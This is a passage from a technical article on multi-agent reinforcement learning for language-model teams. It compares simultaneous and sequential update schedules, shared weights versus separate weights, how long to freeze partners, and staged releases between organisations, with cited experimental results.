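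Feng and colleagues tested both versions with a solver and a verifier on maths problems, and with three agents on questions that require web-style searches. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over 16 attempts.

| Task and model size | Plain GRPO, shared weights | Plain GRPO, separate weights | Per-agent scaling, shared weights | Per-agent scaling, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
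| Maths, 4 billion parameters | 56.8 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 61.1 |
| Maths, 8 billion | 57.8 | 58.1 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3 billion | 34.8 | 34.5 | 36.7 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7 billion | 41.5 | 28.0 | 42.5 | 43.8 |

The score of 28.0 comes from a team that learned to stop calling its search agents. Per-agent scaling raised the score to 43.8 without changing the update schedule. Updating the agents in turn might also have helped, but these experiments didn't test it. With separate weights, plain GRPO failed badly in only one of the four settings, so separate weights don't cause instability by themselves.

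Training can also collapse when there is only one agent. In *RAGEN* (2025), single language models trained on multi-turn tasks, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, often improved at first and then collapsed. Similarly, ReMA's agents repeated themselves at length or produced empty replies under some limits on the number and length of turns. To attribute a collapse to non-stationarity, an experiment would have to show that the collapse disappears when the partner stays fixed.

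### What shared weights change

Many developers give every role in a team the same weights and distinguish the roles only by their prompts. This is a form of parameter sharing, so HATRL's guarantee doesn't apply.

If the roles act one after another and share a reward, the single-agent trust-region bound may apply instead, because the team is formally a single learner that receives different prompts at different steps. When the planner changes, the solver sees new plans, a kind of shift in visited states that the bound already covers. The bound requires the same tiny steps as before, but no extra term for interactions between agents.

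However, training each role now changes the weights that the other roles use. If a planner writes 100 words and a solver writes 900, an objective that averages over all the words gives the solver nine times as much influence. Wan and colleagues average within each turn first and clip the probability ratio of each turn as a whole. On the 133 maths problems, this version reached higher rewards in fewer steps.

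*EviDARL* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2026) runs two agents on the same base model but gives each its own adapter, a small set of additional weights. Training changes one adapter at a time, so one agent can learn while the other stays unchanged. This keeps most of the memory savings of a shared model and still allows sequential updates.

### How long should a partner stay frozen?

EviDARL uses two agents to answer questions about data spread over several tables. One writes a program that extracts the relevant evidence, and the other answers from that evidence. The answering agent learns first because the evidence agent's reward depends on whether the final answer is right, and an unreliable answering agent would make that reward misleading. The agents then take turns learning over several cycles.

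On one benchmark, this training raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57.3% to 67.8%. The gain shows that reinforcement learning helped, but not that alternating the updates did. Li and colleagues state that simultaneous updates make training unstable, but they report no matching simultaneous run, and they acknowledge that alternation doesn't guarantee convergence. They also trained a single policy to do both jobs with similar rewards. It scored 62.0% on questions about two tables and 57.8% on questions about three, while EviDARL scored 70.6% and 61.8%. Because EviDARL uses separate agents and also trains them in turn, this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

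Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, study two agents that land a simulated spacecraft together. The agents, which aren't language models, control different parts of the craft: one has the main engine and the other the side thrusters. In one of the four training methods compared, both agents learn from scratch, taking turns of 20,000 time steps in which one learns while the other is frozen. The paper explains how this length was chosen. Each turn covers about 85 landing attempts and about 20 rollouts.

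They argue against much shorter turns because random starting positions would dominate the updates. If scores vary by 100 points between attempts, the average over 85 attempts is uncertain by about 11 points, but the average over five is uncertain by about 45. An agent that learns from five attempts mostly follows noise, and its partner then has to adapt to that noise, which brings back the moving target. This objection applies to learning from little data, so if advantages are exact, agents can still swap after every update and keep the guarantee.

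Very long turns also cause problems. The learning agent adapts completely to one frozen partner, forgets how to deal with other behaviour and relies on that partner's quirks, so its habits stop working when the partner changes. Simmons and colleagues give these points as reasons for choosing turns of 20,000 steps, not as results from trying several lengths. They mention, without giving figures, that training both roles simultaneously from scratch led to failures the agents couldn't recover from.

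They did measure how well the main-engine agents work with unfamiliar partners. Agents from the alternating method scored 242.7 on average with partners trained by the same method and 222.7 with partners from the other three methods. The confidence interval for this drop includes zero, so the drop may be due to chance. The other three methods train an agent with a pool of 45 frozen partners. Agents from these methods averaged between 244 and 252 across all four kinds of partner, compared with 228 for agents from the alternating method. The variety of training partners may explain the higher scores, but these agents also started with experience of flying the spacecraft alone.

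Training against a frozen partner can also discourage cooperation. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han et al., 2025) analyses a game in which collaborating lowers an agent's reward at first but raises it later if there is enough collaboration. For example, suppose two agents play two rounds, and working alone gives a reward of 0.5 per round. Collaborating in the first round gives only 0.3, but if both agents do it, each gets 1 in the second round instead of 0.5. An agent whose partner collaborates with probability *p* expects a total of 0.8 + 0.5*p* from collaborating and 1 from working alone, so it collaborates only if *p* is at least 0.4.

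If the frozen partner collaborates 30% of the time, the learning agent's best reply is to work alone. The partner then has even less incentive to collaborate when its turn comes. Both end up working alone for a reward of 1 each, although mutual collaboration would give each of them 1.3. Simultaneous best replies from the same start give the same result, so the starting policies matter more here than the update schedule.

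In longer versions of the game, Park and colleagues found that an agent trained against a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating, even when the partner collaborated 50% to 70% of the time. Two agents that optimised jointly collaborated much more. But Park and colleagues calculated this joint equilibrium by working backwards from the last round, not by training agents, so it doesn't show that simultaneous learners would find it.

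### Agents from separate organisations

Suppose one company's purchasing agent deals with another company's sales agent, and each company updates its agent when it likes. The table compares this situation with the conditions under which the improvement and safety theorems hold.

| Condition | Team trained by one developer | Agents from separate organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The developer can set one | Usually fails, because each agent serves its own organisation |
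| Known update order | The developer chooses it | Fails unless the organisations coordinate |
| Visible changes | Later agents can use earlier agents' new policies | Fails unless the organisations disclose them |
| Common limit on change | The developer can enforce it | Fails, because any organisation can replace its model outright |
| Feasible start | The developer can test the whole team | Unknown until someone tests the agents together |

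The failure of the first condition is the most serious. The purchasing agent can raise its own return by lowering the sales agent's, so even a perfectly sequential schedule wouldn't make both returns rise. The results for opposed goals don't provide a guarantee here either, because they assume both sides follow particular learning rules.

Self-interested agents can follow a known order if a central body organises it. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025), a mediator decides which agent acts first in each state, to make the agents' returns fairer. The mediator also coordinates learning, so that it and the agents update one at a time. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi add that simultaneous learning usually led to similar solutions, so the agreed update order was convenient but not essential in their games.

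Publishing an agent's new weights isn't enough to make its changes visible to other agents. Lin and colleagues point out that one neural network can't practically use another's weights as input, because it can't interpret millions of numbers as a description of behaviour. They instead write policies as program code. A language model reads the other agent's code and writes a policy in response, while the other agent's code stays fixed. This worked in several small coordination games and a grid-based foraging task. It would help with agents whose behaviour is mostly set by readable code, but not with behaviour that depends on a model's weights.

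An organisation could support a HAPPO-style correction without releasing its agent's old or new policy. Computing the factor *M* requires only the probabilities that the two policies assign to the actions in the recorded data, so a partner could submit its records and receive the ratios of new to old probabilities. However, those records might contain confidential conversations, and the ratios wouldn't show how the new agent behaves in situations the records don't cover.

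Agents owned by different organisations don't necessarily have separate policies. If the organisations build on the same provider's model, an update by the provider can change all of their agents on the same day. The effect resembles parameter sharing, except that the change isn't optimised for a common reward and no single organisation tests the result.

### Staged releases, notice and retesting

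Organisations can adopt parts of sequential updating without meeting all the theorems' conditions. They can release a new version to a small share of users first, tell partners before releasing it, or retest their own agent whenever a partner's agent changes. The case for these measures rests mainly on reasoning from simple games, since few of the experiments above involve separately owned agents.

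A staged release by itself can be misleading if two organisations run one at the same time. Suppose the agents in the two-number game belong to different companies that want the same outcome. Each company uses its new version in a fraction *p* of interactions, chosen independently. The average return then changes by

$$\Delta J = 0.5p - p^2$$

The second term is the game's cross term, which arises only in interactions where both versions are new. At *p* = 5%, the return rises by 0.0225, so both trials look successful, but at full release it falls by 0.5. The trials barely reveal the problem because only one interaction in 400 pairs the two new versions.

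If company 1 completes its release before company 2 starts its trial, 5% of interactions during the trial pair the two new versions. The trial then lowers the average return by 0.0375, and company 2 can cancel its release while the other 95% of interactions still use its old version. With advance notice, company 2 could recalculate its update for company 1's new version, as in a sequential update, and the return would rise. Notice therefore prevents more wasted work than a trial does, but only if the partner learns enough about the new behaviour.

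SAT's experiments on replacing team members give some direct support for retesting. Xie and colleagues started with three 4-billion-parameter models. Replacing one with an 8-billion-parameter model from another family lowered the team's score by 0.6 points, from 56.5, while a 12-billion-parameter replacement raised it by 3.2. Replacing two with larger models from the original family raised it by 10.4. (The paper's text gives a slightly lower starting score than its table, but the changes agree.) A larger partner is therefore not always better. The team trained together further after each replacement before being scored, so the results don't show how well it would work immediately after a replacement, which matters more for deployed agents.

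Xie and colleagues also describe a way to introduce a replacement gradually, by starting the new agent from a mixture of the old and new models' action probabilities that is as close to the new model as a KL limit allows. Suppose the old model chooses an action 90% of the time and the new one chooses it 10% of the time. With a limit of 0.01, the value in most of their replacement tests, the mixture chooses it about 85.5% of the time. Unlike a release to 5% of users, this limits the change in every interaction. But it requires running both models, and they must assign probabilities to the same set of actions, which is difficult for language models that divide text into different units.

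### Cost, competition and adaptation without updates

Retesting takes more work as the number of agents grows. If ten organisations each release an update every month and retest with all nine partners, they run 90 joint tests a month. Giving each organisation its own week to update would reduce the overlap between updates, but a full round would then take ten weeks. Organisations whose agents hardly affect one another could share a week, like agents in the same batch, but this would require knowing which agents those are.

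Competition makes it harder for companies to accept waiting their turn to update their agents, because a company that delays its release may lose customers to one that doesn't. Fixes for security flaws also can't wait for the company's turn. Announcing an update in advance can help an opponent too. In matching pennies, a player who learns the other's new policy before it takes effect can prepare to exploit any bias in it. Organisations with opposed goals might therefore agree to disclose safety-related changes but keep their bargaining strategies private, and partners would then have to test for undisclosed changes.

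Even a perfect update schedule would not control how agents adapt without changing their weights. A language model's replies depend on the conversation so far, and some agents also keep notes from one conversation to the next. Researchers can model such an agent as a fixed policy whose state includes the whole history. But a short test then covers only a small part of the policy, so testers need to run conversations of realistic length with the agent's actual partner.

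Two fixed policies can also destabilise each other. Suppose one sales agent sets its price 25% above a competitor's, and the competitor's agent sets its price 2% below the first one's. Each cycle of responses raises both prices by 22.5%, and after 12 cycles they are more than 11 times as high. Neither company has updated its agent, so sequential releases wouldn't stop the rise, but a price cap on either agent would.
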